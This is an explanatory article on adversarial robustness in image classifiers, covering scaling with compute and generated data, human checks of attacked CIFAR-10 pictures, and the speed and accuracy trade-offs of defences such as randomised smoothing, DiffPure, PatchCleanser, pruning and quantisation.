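Increasing training time 16-fold added 3.7 points, or about 3 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the prediction for WideResNets. Training for longer helped slightly more than using a larger model that took about the same time to train. The 74.97% model is more robust than the 73.71% network that led RobustBench.

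Changing the architecture can also save a good deal of computation. After 2,000 epochs, the base transformer was slightly more robust than the 70.69% WideResNet, with 21.9 billion FLOPs per image instead of 38.8 billion. A scaling law fitted to WideResNets can't predict such improvements.

### What generated images add

Adding generated images improves robustness much more than a tenfold increase in computation does. Wu and colleagues trained the base transformer for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images. Trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, it correctly classified 56.9% of images attacked with 40-step PGD. This rose to 73.6% with only generated images, and to 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

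These runs all lasted the same number of epochs, so the 17-point gain came from the data. A network trained only on the real photographs processes each one about 1,000 times. As Schmidt and colleagues found, it can learn to resist attacks on those photographs but not on new ones.

Scaling studies usually leave out the computation needed to generate the images. Debenedetti and colleagues consider it negligible compared with adversarial training, partly because many training runs can share one set of images.

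The gain may not fully carry over to pictures outside the benchmark. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that the large generated datasets contain pictures much more similar to the CIFAR-style test pictures than the original training photographs are. The test pictures with the closest matches benefited most. Training on about 1% of the generated pictures, chosen for their similarity to the test pictures, could give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

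A generator that produces tens of millions of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object will produce some near-copies of test pictures by chance. This isn't cheating, and a developer can't exploit the 1% without knowing the test pictures in advance. But if near-copies account for much of the improvement, a model may be noticeably less robust on pictures that the generator doesn't cover. Testing these models on newly taken photographs would help show whether this is the case.

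### A plateau near 90%

With the best image generator that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the formula's floor corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 84%. A larger model or more images would not raise accuracy above that limit unless the images also improved. With perfect images (an FID of zero), the floor falls to 0.48 and the limit rises to about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation their best network used, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. According to the formula, the most efficient use of that computation would be to train a model with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy would still be about a point below the plateau.

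The figure of 10³⁰ is very uncertain. Near the plateau, halving the remaining distance to it takes more than 300 times as much computation, so a small error in the estimate of either the plateau or human performance changes the figure by orders of magnitude. The prediction also extrapolates to more than a billion times the computation of the largest training run used in the fit.

The plateau depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that handles low-quality images better, and its floor of 0.52 corresponds to a limit of about 87%. A third method, a simple power law, has no floor. The conclusion that returns are diminishing is more reliable because it requires less extrapolation. The plateau estimate also assumes today's training methods and architectures, so it doesn't rule out reaching the same accuracy with less computation.

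### Pictures that no longer show their label

A limit below 100% could be a flaw in the formula, or it could mean that some attacked pictures have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people sorted the attacked versions into the ten classes, with no time limit, and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, classified the attacked versions too.

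The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four human judges gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the judges chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, the attack had added features of a bird or a deer to some pictures. The other invalid pictures were mostly too unclear to recognise.

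So these 727 pictures aren't, by definition, adversarial examples. The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to affect the label is wrong for about 7% of the test set, at least when the attack targets this network. One likely reason is that a robust network has learned to ignore the faint patterns that fool an ordinary one, so the attacker has to alter edges, textures and colours that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that attackers could use very robust models to make pictures that deceive people.

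Assuming the three people would have classified all the remaining 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31% on the same assumption. So the network's score of 73.71% is closer to human performance than it seems. Without the 727 invalid pictures, the network scores 79.49% and the average person 96.46%.

The human average is close to the predicted plateau of 90%, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as support for their scaling law. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons:

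- All three judges were members of the research team and knew CIFAR-10 well. Three people are also too few to give a precise average.
- The 90.46% assumes that people make no mistakes on the pictures the network got right, so it is more of an upper estimate.
- The judges also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack doesn't explain all of their errors.
- The attacker designed the changes to fool the network, and nobody attacked the people directly.

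Even so, many of the invalid pictures clearly show the wrong animal, and a larger panel would probably also reject many of them. A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target for this benchmark.

Invalid pictures can also turn up during training. After the 10-step attack used to train the networks, one picture labelled "horse" looked like something between a horse and a dog. Training a network to call such a picture a horse teaches it a doubtful answer, and removing these pictures might improve the result.

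### ImageNet with a billion pictures

On ImageNet, far more computation produced a much larger gain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with about 1 billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and 83.9% clean accuracy. The previous best robust accuracy was 59.6%, from a model with 197 million parameters. The gain of 11.4 points took about 12 times as much computation.

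Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels. A fixed language network turned each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learned to produce a similar list for the matching picture, even when the picture had been attacked. The system classifies a picture by comparing its list with the lists for the names of the 1,000 classes.

Wang and colleagues did most of the training on shrunken pictures with an attack of only one or two steps, then finished with a short period on full-size pictures and three steps. Training in the usual way would have taken about 20 times as much computation. In a test on a small model, shrinking the pictures to 112 by 112 pixels cut the computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Without the short final stage, robust accuracy fell from 52.5% to 39.3%.

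The table shows how accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack changed with a larger model, more data and longer training. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million pictures.

| Model | Training pictures | Length of training | Relative computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet | Standard | 1 | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet | Standard | 3 | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet | Standard | 11 | 54.9% |
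| Large | ImageNet-21K | Standard | 3 | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K | Longer | 7 | 58.3% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K | Longer | 16 | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million from the web | Much longer | 18 | 62.2% |
| Huge | Over 1 billion from the web | Much longer | 77 | 68.2% |

On ordinary ImageNet, replacing the large model with the huge one tripled the computation and added only 0.2 points. Training the large model on ImageNet-21K instead added 1.4 points with no extra computation. With more training images, the huge model was 2.2 points better than the large one. From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by about 8 points per tenfold increase in computation, far more than on CIFAR-10, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau.

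The billion-parameter model also resisted attacks it hadn't trained on. Against attacks limited by the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel value, its robust accuracy was 70.4%, about 14 points above the previous best for a model trained the same way.

The scores of 71% on ImageNet and 74% on CIFAR-10 come from different tests, so their similarity doesn't show that the two problems are equally close to a solution. On ImageNet the attacker may change each pixel value only half as much, but the pictures have about 50 times as many values. The classifier also has to choose among 1,000 classes instead of 10. Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the 5,000 ImageNet pictures that RobustBench uses, not the full validation set. None of these studies measured how many attacked ImageNet pictures remain recognisable, so the CIFAR-10 plateau of 90% can't be assumed to apply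 to ImageNet.

A newer result suggests that progress on ImageNet may be slowing. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack with generated images and larger models, about half a point more than in 2024. They also ran into a new problem, with the training loss oscillating before the model overfitted. One small improvement isn't enough to show that progress has plateaued, since few groups can afford training runs of this size.

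Scaling also helps models without adversarial training, but against a weaker kind of attack. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models on pictures with coloured masks, pasted objects, noise and changes of artistic style. None of the attacks used knowledge of the model, so the results provide little evidence about white-box attacks. The attack success rate averaged about 13 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size, and about 3 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two figures partly measure the same thing.

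### Accuracy on unaltered pictures

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose compared with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matching architecture | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −5.9 |
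| CIFAR-10, overall length 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

Comparing with the best ordinary model overstates the effect of adversarial training, because that model may have a better design or more training data. Matching the architecture is fairer, but about half of the matches are only approximate. For CIFAR-100, using only exact matches reduces the difference from 17.5 points to 14.0.

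On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model gets 0.5% of pictures wrong. The ten most robust models average 6.35%, a loss of about 6 points and nearly 13 times as many mistakes. For a developer who expects few attacks, the extra mistakes could easily outweigh the benefit of robustness. A system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one has the smallest gap on this benchmark, 4.3 points.

More computation also seems to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, 3.7 points below the best ordinary model. Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter ImageNet model reaches 83.9%, which is 7.1 points below the best ordinary model but slightly above the median of 82.6% for ordinary models in Bunzel's comparison. However, an ordinary model trained on the same billion pictures would probably be more accurate too, so the 83.9% doesn't show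 how much adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy at that scale. *VanillaBench* includes neither of these robust models, and the most robust ImageNet model it does include reaches only 62.12% under AutoAttack.

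## Which defences slow a model down every time it is used?

Adversarial training makes a model slow to build, but the finished network classifies a picture as fast as an ordinary network of the same design. Other defences add computation every time the model is used. They may use a larger network, run a network on many altered copies of the picture, or clean the picture with a second network first. Measured slowdowns range from about 1% to a factor of almost 300.

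### A larger network

Many robust models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come in two sizes of the same design, WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16. The first number is the number of layers, and the second sets their width. Debenedetti and colleagues list 10.5 billion FLOPs per image for the smaller network and 77.6 billion for the larger, about 7.4 times as many.

The best comparison is on CIFAR-100, where one group trained a larger and a smaller network with the same method and 50 million generated images. On RobustBench, the larger network has 42.66% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the smaller one has 38.77%. Their clean accuracies are 75.22% and 72.58%, respectively.

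Across the two datasets, the leaderboard has six more pairs in which a single paper trained both sizes with the same amount of extra data. The larger network scored between 2.0 and 3.5 points higher in these pairs. One of the papers also trained a still larger network, WideResNet-106-16, on CIFAR-10. It reached 64.58%, barely more than the 64.20% of WideResNet-70-16.

Better training can help more than a larger network, and it doesn't slow down each answer. The small CIFAR-100 network that scores 38.77% comes from a 2023 paper, while a large one from 2021, trained with 1 million generated images, scores only 34.64%.

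### From FLOPs to milliseconds

A network with 7.4 times as many FLOPs doesn't necessarily take 7.4 times as long to run. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that an undefended WideResNet-28-10 took 0.055 seconds to classify one picture on a V100, a data-centre GPU. The V100 is rated at roughly 15 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the network's 10.5 billion operations should take less than a millisecond.

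Most of the other 54 milliseconds was probably spent starting each layer's program, moving numbers in and out of memory, and on general software overhead. Processing a single small picture also leaves much of the chip idle. A larger network can use some of that capacity, so its delay on one picture may grow much less than its FLOPs. With large batches the chip is already busy, so the time should grow more nearly in proportion to the FLOPs.

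Removing operations can make a network slower. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) altered ViT-B, a standard vision transformer that divides a picture into 196 squares. Its attention layers normally compare every square with every other, which makes 19,110 pairs. One altered version compares each square only with the other three in its group, which makes 294 pairs, yet it processed 166.7 pictures per second, down from 191.7.

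Attention accounts for only a small part of the arithmetic at this image size, so there was little to save. The software also had to rearrange the data in memory for each group, which took longer than the skipped comparisons would have. Measured times are therefore better evidence than FLOPs wherever both exist.

### Randomised smoothing

Some defences run the same network many times. The best-known is randomised smoothing, which earlier researchers had proposed and for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest possible guarantee of its kind. It turns any classifier into a certified defence, one with a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the answer. To classify a picture:

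1. Make n copies and add different random noise to each. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and count how often it gives each class.
3. Return the most frequent class, or no answer if its lead could easily be due to chance.

The developer has to train the classifier on noisy images, because one trained only on clean images would do badly on them. The guarantee doesn't depend on anything else about the network, so the method works with networks of any size.

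Suppose that the classifier gives the top class for a share p of all possible noisy copies. The smoothed answer then can't change as long as the attacker's change has an overall length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%, so a share of 84% with σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of about 0.5.

The proof uses the classifier that an attack would hurt most. An attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by some distance d. Among all classifiers that assign a share p of the original cloud to the top class, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After the move, the top class's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a move of 0.25 lowers the share from 84% to 69%, and a move of 0.5 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier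 keeps at least as large a share, so the top class still wins for any move smaller than 0.5.

### The price of certainty

No one can run a network on all possible noisy copies, so the software has to estimate p from a sample. If all n copies in the sample give the same class and the acceptable error rate is α, the safe lower limit for p is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the best possible results are:

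| Copies | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many copies makes the radius only about 2.5 times as large, and each tenfold increase in copies adds less than the one before.

The usual CIFAR-10 budget lets an attacker change each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, which allows a total change of length 1.74. Certifying that budget at this noise level takes more than 10,000 noisy copies, even if the classifier gives the same answer on all of them. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual budget of 4/255 allows a change of length about 6.1, which is far too large to certify at this noise level. More noise would increase the certified radius, but it also hides the content of the picture. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier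 with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and was certifiably correct within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of pictures. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and the share certified within a radius of 3 was 12%.

### Predicting and certifying

Finding the most frequent class takes far fewer copies than proving how large a change the prediction can withstand. Cohen and colleagues used about 100,000 copies to certify each picture, which took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on an RTX 2080 Ti. Predicting the class of an ImageNet picture from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The chip can process the copies in batches.

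With a smaller sample, the classifier more often gives no answer. If the votes split between two classes and the acceptable error rate is 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 of 100 votes for the classifier to answer. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the classifier gave no answer 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. At the speed of the certification runs, 10,000 copies would take about 11 seconds.

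A developer can certify a set of test pictures once, before release, and then use only the faster predictions. This estimates the share of similar pictures on which the smoothed classifier should withstand an attack, but it doesn't certify any particular new picture. An attacker can also make a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The most frequent class stays the same, but with a small sample the system will often give no answer. In a system that always has to act, this could matter as much as a wrong answer.

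### Diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues' defence, DiffPure, cleans each picture before an ordinary classifier sees it. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of generator that can also supply extra training pictures. DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked picture x:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The constant a sets how much of the original picture remains. At the CIFAR-10 setting, the picture keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 brightness levels, five times the attacker's budget of 8. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 steps. This should also remove the faint attack pattern, while the model restores the shapes that are still visible.

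Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked pictures become statistically more alike as the noise increases. But too much noise hides what the picture shows, and the diffusion model may restore a different object. The right amount of noise therefore depends on the attack.

DiffPure's 100 steps must run one after another. On a V100, classifying one CIFAR-10 picture took 10.56 seconds, compared with 0.055 without the defence, or about 190 times as long. An ImageNet picture needed 150 steps and took 17.14 seconds instead of 0.062, or 276 times as long. Newer chips would shorten these times, but they would also speed up the undefended classifier. Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time tasks.

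In return for this slowdown, DiffPure seemed to give excellent robustness. With a WideResNet-28-10 that had no adversarial training, its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 70.64%, higher than that of the best adversarially trained networks at the time. DiffPure also needs no retraining for new kinds of attack. Against an attack that slightly bends the picture instead of changing its brightness, its reported accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained on brightness changes.

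### How later attacks lowered the figure

The 100 steps that make DiffPure slow also weakened its original test. An attack on the whole system needs gradients through every step, but storing the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead recomputed them with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice small numerical errors can make the gradients misleading.

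Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked a shortened version of DiffPure that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. This version fits in memory, so they could compute its gradients directly. They ran PGD for 200 steps, averaging the gradients over 20 random runs at each step. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with gradients from the adjoint method, but 46.84% with the directly computed gradients.

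For the larger WideResNet-70-16, Lee and Kim measured 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) used a stronger attack and measured 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original paper. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained networks of the same two sizes scored 66.0% and 70.0% under PGD, and they need no purification. The DiffPure figures come from only 512 images, so they could be off by a few points, but the gap is much larger. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also accepts that the early results overestimated the gain.

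Lee and Kim tried to improve the defence by purifying each picture eight times, adding little noise at first and more later. They repeated the whole process ten times and combined the answers. This takes 470 noise-removing steps per run, or 4,700 in total, compared with DiffPure's 100. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 55.82% with the smaller network, still about ten points below adversarial training. On ImageNet, their method scored 42.15%, slightly better than the 39.11% of an adversarially trained network of the same design, although the attack there had only 20 steps.

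Using both defences together doesn't seem to help either. Nie and colleagues found that purification made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they used a stronger attack. One such classifier scored 69.03% alone and 58.24% behind a purifier with only five noise-removing steps. One possible reason is that purification changes the picture in ways that weren't covered in the classifier's training, and gives the attacker a second network to exploit.

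DiffPure may still be useful against attackers who don't know about it, or against kinds of attack that no one trained for. But the 55.0% figure for bent pictures came from the same adjoint method, so it may also be too high.

### Two classifiers instead of one

An ensemble runs several networks and combines their answers. The benefit can be small if all the networks have the same purpose. RobustBench lists an ensemble of three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks from 2020 with 51.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A single ResNet-18, a smaller network from 2022, has 52.48% without extra training images.

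Combining a robust network with an ordinary one has a different purpose, which is to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training gives up. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, do this without any further training. They calculate the final score for each class as

(1 − w) · s + w · r

Here s is 1 for the ordinary network's chosen class and 0 for all others, and r is the robust network's probability for the class. On CIFAR-100 the weight w is 0.986, so the ordinary network can change the answer only when the robust network's top class leads the ordinary network's choice by less than about 1.4 percentage points. For example, if the robust network gives 50.5% to "wolf" and 49.5% to "fox", and the ordinary network chooses "fox", the final answer is "fox".

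Mixing an ordinary network with a robust one works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS strengthens this tendency by adjusting the robust network's scores before mixing, so that large gaps between the top score and the next one grow and most small gaps stay small. An attacker can easily fool the ordinary network, but must also lower the robust network's confidence to fool the mixture.

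The computation is simply the sum for the two networks:

| Dataset | Billion FLOPs, robust network alone | Billion FLOPs, mixed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 121.0 | 151.0 | 93.27% → 95.19% | 71.07% → 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.6 | 107.6 | 75.22% → 83.08% | 42.67% → 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 68.1 | 136.9 | 78.92% → 81.48% | 59.56% → 58.50% |

The best trade-off by far is on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by almost eight points while computation increases by 39% and robustness falls by less than one point. Bai and colleagues give no running times. Neither network depends on the other's results, so a system with two chips could run both at once and wait only for the slower one.

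The ordinary network's all-or-nothing vote causes gradient masking, so Bai and colleagues used a smooth version of the system in their attack. They also gave the attack access to the robust network's unadjusted scores, which lowered the measured CIFAR-100 accuracy from 42.97% to 41.80%.

### Covering up patches

In a patch attack, the attacker chooses one region of a picture and can put anything there, including something visible like a printed sticker. *PatchCleanser* (2021) defends against this by covering parts of the picture with a set of masks, arranged so that at least one of them completely hides the patch, wherever it is.

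PatchCleanser first runs the classifier on several copies of the picture, each covered by a different mask. If all the answers match, it returns that answer. If some differ from the majority, it takes each differing copy, adds every mask in turn, and runs the classifier again. If a copy's answer stays the same under all the added masks, PatchCleanser returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

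Suppose that the classifier gets the clean picture right under every possible pair of masks. No patch of the expected size can then change the result:

- One of the first masks hides the patch, so at least one copy gets the right answer. If all answers match, they are therefore all correct.
- If a copy has a wrong answer, one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the answer to the right one. The wrong answer therefore fails the second test.
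- If the copy with the hidden patch is in the minority, it keeps the right answer under every second mask and passes.

PatchCleanser slows a model down because it runs the model many times on each picture. Xiang and colleagues compared several defences on the same GPU, an RTX A4000, using ImageNet pictures and a square patch covering 2% of the picture. ViT-B processed 191.7 pictures per second undefended and 2.1 with PatchCleanser, which made it about 91 times slower. With PatchCleanser, it was certifiably correct on 61.1% of pictures, and its clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives slightly higher figures from the original paper, which used more training data.

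The speed tests used clean pictures, which usually need only the first round. Attacked pictures are more likely to need the second round, which adds time, so a real system would need spare capacity.

### Masking later in the network

PatchCURE, the defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, avoids repeating the whole network. Its first layers run only once, and each value they produce depends on a limited part of the picture. A patch can therefore corrupt only a limited number of these values. In each direction this number is at most

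(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the area each value depends on, and s the distance between neighbouring areas, all in pixels. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, the patch corrupts at most 6 values in each direction. PatchCURE covers these values instead of the pixels and repeats only the remaining layers for each mask.

The developer can choose how many of the 12 main layers run only once. The first four rows after the undefended network show one version of PatchCURE with different choices.

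| Defence | Main layers that run once | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser | 0 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest version is only 1% slower than the undefended network because it repeats only a small final layer, but it loses 5.4 points of clean accuracy and is the most sensitive to patches larger than 2%. Repeating more layers recovers most of the clean accuracy but adds less than four points of certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues got above 60% only with a version that processed 2.0 pictures per second.

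Slower defences aren't always more robust. ECViT, an earlier method that classifies many cropped pieces of a picture, processed 2.25 pictures per second with 41.7% certified accuracy. The fastest version of PatchCURE is quicker and has higher certified accuracy.

A system that only has to raise an alarm can be more robust at the same speed. One fast PatchCURE version either gave the right answer or warned of an attack on 64.7% of pictures, at 196.8 pictures per second. But it was also right on only 64.7% of clean pictures, so false alarms would be common. Both defences need an estimate of the patch's size and shape in advance, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the real patch is larger.

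### The costs compared

Robustness figures in the table are comparable only between rows with the same benchmark. Even the two CIFAR-10 figures come from different attacks, AutoAttack for the larger network and PGD with averaged slopes for DiffPure. "Certified" marks figures with a mathematical guarantee.

| Defence | Benchmark | Extra work per picture | Measured slowdown | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
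| WideResNet-70-16 instead of 28-10 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 7.4 times the FLOPs | No time given | 38.8% → 42.7% |
| MixedNUTS instead of WideResNet-70-16 alone | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | One run of a second network | No time given | 42.7% → 41.8%, with clean accuracy up 7.9 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 instead of 28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.4 times the FLOPs | No time given | 60.7% → 64.2% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100 runs of a diffusion model | 190 times | 0% → 46.8% |
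| Randomised smoothing, predicting | ImageNet, overall length 0.5 | 99 more runs | 0.15 seconds in total | 49%, certified on test pictures |
| Randomised smoothing, certifying | ImageNet, overall length 0.5 | About 100,000 more runs | 110 seconds in total | 49%, certified |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet, one 2% patch | One run per mask, more if answers differ | 91 times | 0% → 61.1%, certified |
| PatchCURE, 6 layers run once | ImageNet, one 2% patch | Other 6 layers repeated for each mask | 5.6 times | 0% → 47.5%, certified |
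| PatchCURE, all 12 layers run once | ImageNet, one 2% patch | Small final layer repeated for each mask | 1.01 times | 0% → 44.2%, certified |

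## Can a robust model be made small and fast?

A robust network can often be much smaller than the first one to reach the same robust accuracy. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 79 million parameters to 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An earlier network of the same general design had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. Both took the same amount of computation to train, but the smaller one needs less than a third as much to classify each picture. Some of the computation that robustness seemed to require was therefore unnecessary, though it is hard to tell how much.

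### A smaller network and more pictures

With the same training compute, a network 3.4 times smaller can train on 3.4 times as many pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws all indicate that the 267-million-parameter network was too large for its compute budget, so it was limited by the number of training pictures rather than by its capacity.

A developer can also go below the size that makes the best use of training computation. A smaller network has a higher loss, and extra pictures have to lower the loss by the same amount. With Bartoldson and colleagues' constants filled in, the rule is approximately

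d = (1 − 0.92 × (n^−0.24 − 1))^(−1/0.23)

where n is the new size as a fraction of the best size, and d is how many times as many pictures the network then needs. For n = 0.5, d is about 2.2. Half the parameters times 2.2 times the pictures comes to 1.1, so halving the network costs about 10% more training computation.

| Size, relative to the best size | Pictures needed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
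| 1/2 | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1/4 | 7 times | 1.8 times |
| 1/10 | 140 times | 14 times |

Bartoldson and colleagues give the 10% figure. The other two rows are rough because they are calculated from the formula with rounded constants. Below about a twentieth of the best size, the formula has no solution, so no number of pictures would make up for the missing parameters.

Halving the network is well worth it for anyone who will run it billions of times, because the extra 10% of training computation is needed only once. But the developer needs a generator that can produce the additional pictures at the same quality.

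### Removing weights

Pruning starts with a large trained network and sets most of its weights to zero. The traditional rule removes the smallest weights, on the assumption that they matter least. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, doubted that this holds for robust networks, and let the attack decide instead:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give each weight an importance score, which starts in proportion to the weight. Run attacked pictures through the network with only the highest-scoring weights switched on, and adjust all the scores to lower the loss. A weight that is switched off can come back if its score rises.
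3. Delete the weights with the lowest scores, and continue adversarial training with the rest.

The table shows robust accuracy under 50-step PGD for WideResNet-28-4, a fairly narrow network, on CIFAR-10.

| Weights removed | Traditional rule | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 90% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| 95% | 48.8% | 54.2% |
| 99% | 36.1% | 47.3% |

Pruning a full network worked better than training a sparse one from scratch. Sehwag and colleagues also trained another network, VGG-16, from scratch with only 1% of the usual weights, and it reached 24.6% robust accuracy. HYDRA reached 41.7% by pruning a full VGG-16 to the same size. Networks trained on ImageNet could be pruned much less before accuracy suffered. Removing 95% of the weights from a ResNet-50 cut its robust accuracy from 32.0% to 21.4% and its clean accuracy from 60.2% to 47.1%.

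Many other pruning methods followed, and their reported results were often too high. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, found 26 methods, only nine of which had been tested with AutoAttack. They re-tested the methods that had working code, using the same networks for each. Robust accuracy was up to 6.4 points lower than the original papers had reported with PGD. HYDRA reduced a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 46.9% to 43.3% with 90% of the weights removed, and to 38.8% with 99% removed.

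When 99% of the weights were removed, the best method was HARP, which also learns how many to remove from each layer. The robust accuracy of its ResNet-18 fell from 49.5% to 45.5%. Piras and colleagues got part of this benefit with very little extra computation by keeping the traditional rule but using a formula to set a different share for each layer. This raised robust accuracy at 99% from 30.0% to 37.0%.

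### Why a pruned network may be no faster

A network with 99% of its weights set to zero needs far less storage, but it isn't 100 times faster. Graphics chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered zeros leave the blocks the same size. Piras and colleagues note that removing individual weights gives only a limited speedup on ordinary hardware.

Removing whole filters makes the blocks smaller but leaves less choice about what to remove. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of the filters from VGG-16, robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0%, even with HYDRA. Newer methods do better. In the re-test by Piras and colleagues, when removing only whole filters from ResNet-18, TwinRep scored 45.6% at 50% sparsity and 44.3% at 90%. The unpruned ResNet-18 networks there scored between 43.5% and 49.5%, so the loss seems to be a few points at most.

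### Using fewer bits

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, usually as one of 256 levels (8 bits) instead of a 32-bit number. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, the levels are about 0.004 apart, and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.002. The network takes a quarter of the memory and runs faster on chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic.

Converting a robust network to 8 bits reduces its robustness very little. Sehwag and colleagues lost less than half a point when they converted their pruned networks. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning of Compressed Neural Networks*, found no loss on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The rounding errors probably do little harm because no attacker chooses them, so they mostly cancel out, like random noise.

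The training done after compression matters far more. Compressed networks usually get a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, to recover lost accuracy. Thorsteinsson and colleagues compared fine-tuning on ordinary pictures with fine-tuning on attacked ones. The uncompressed network had 57.2% robust accuracy.

| Compression | No fine-tuning | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
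| Half the filters removed | 35.3% | 3.3% | 57.1% |
| 8-bit weights | 58.1% | 4.0% | 57.2% |

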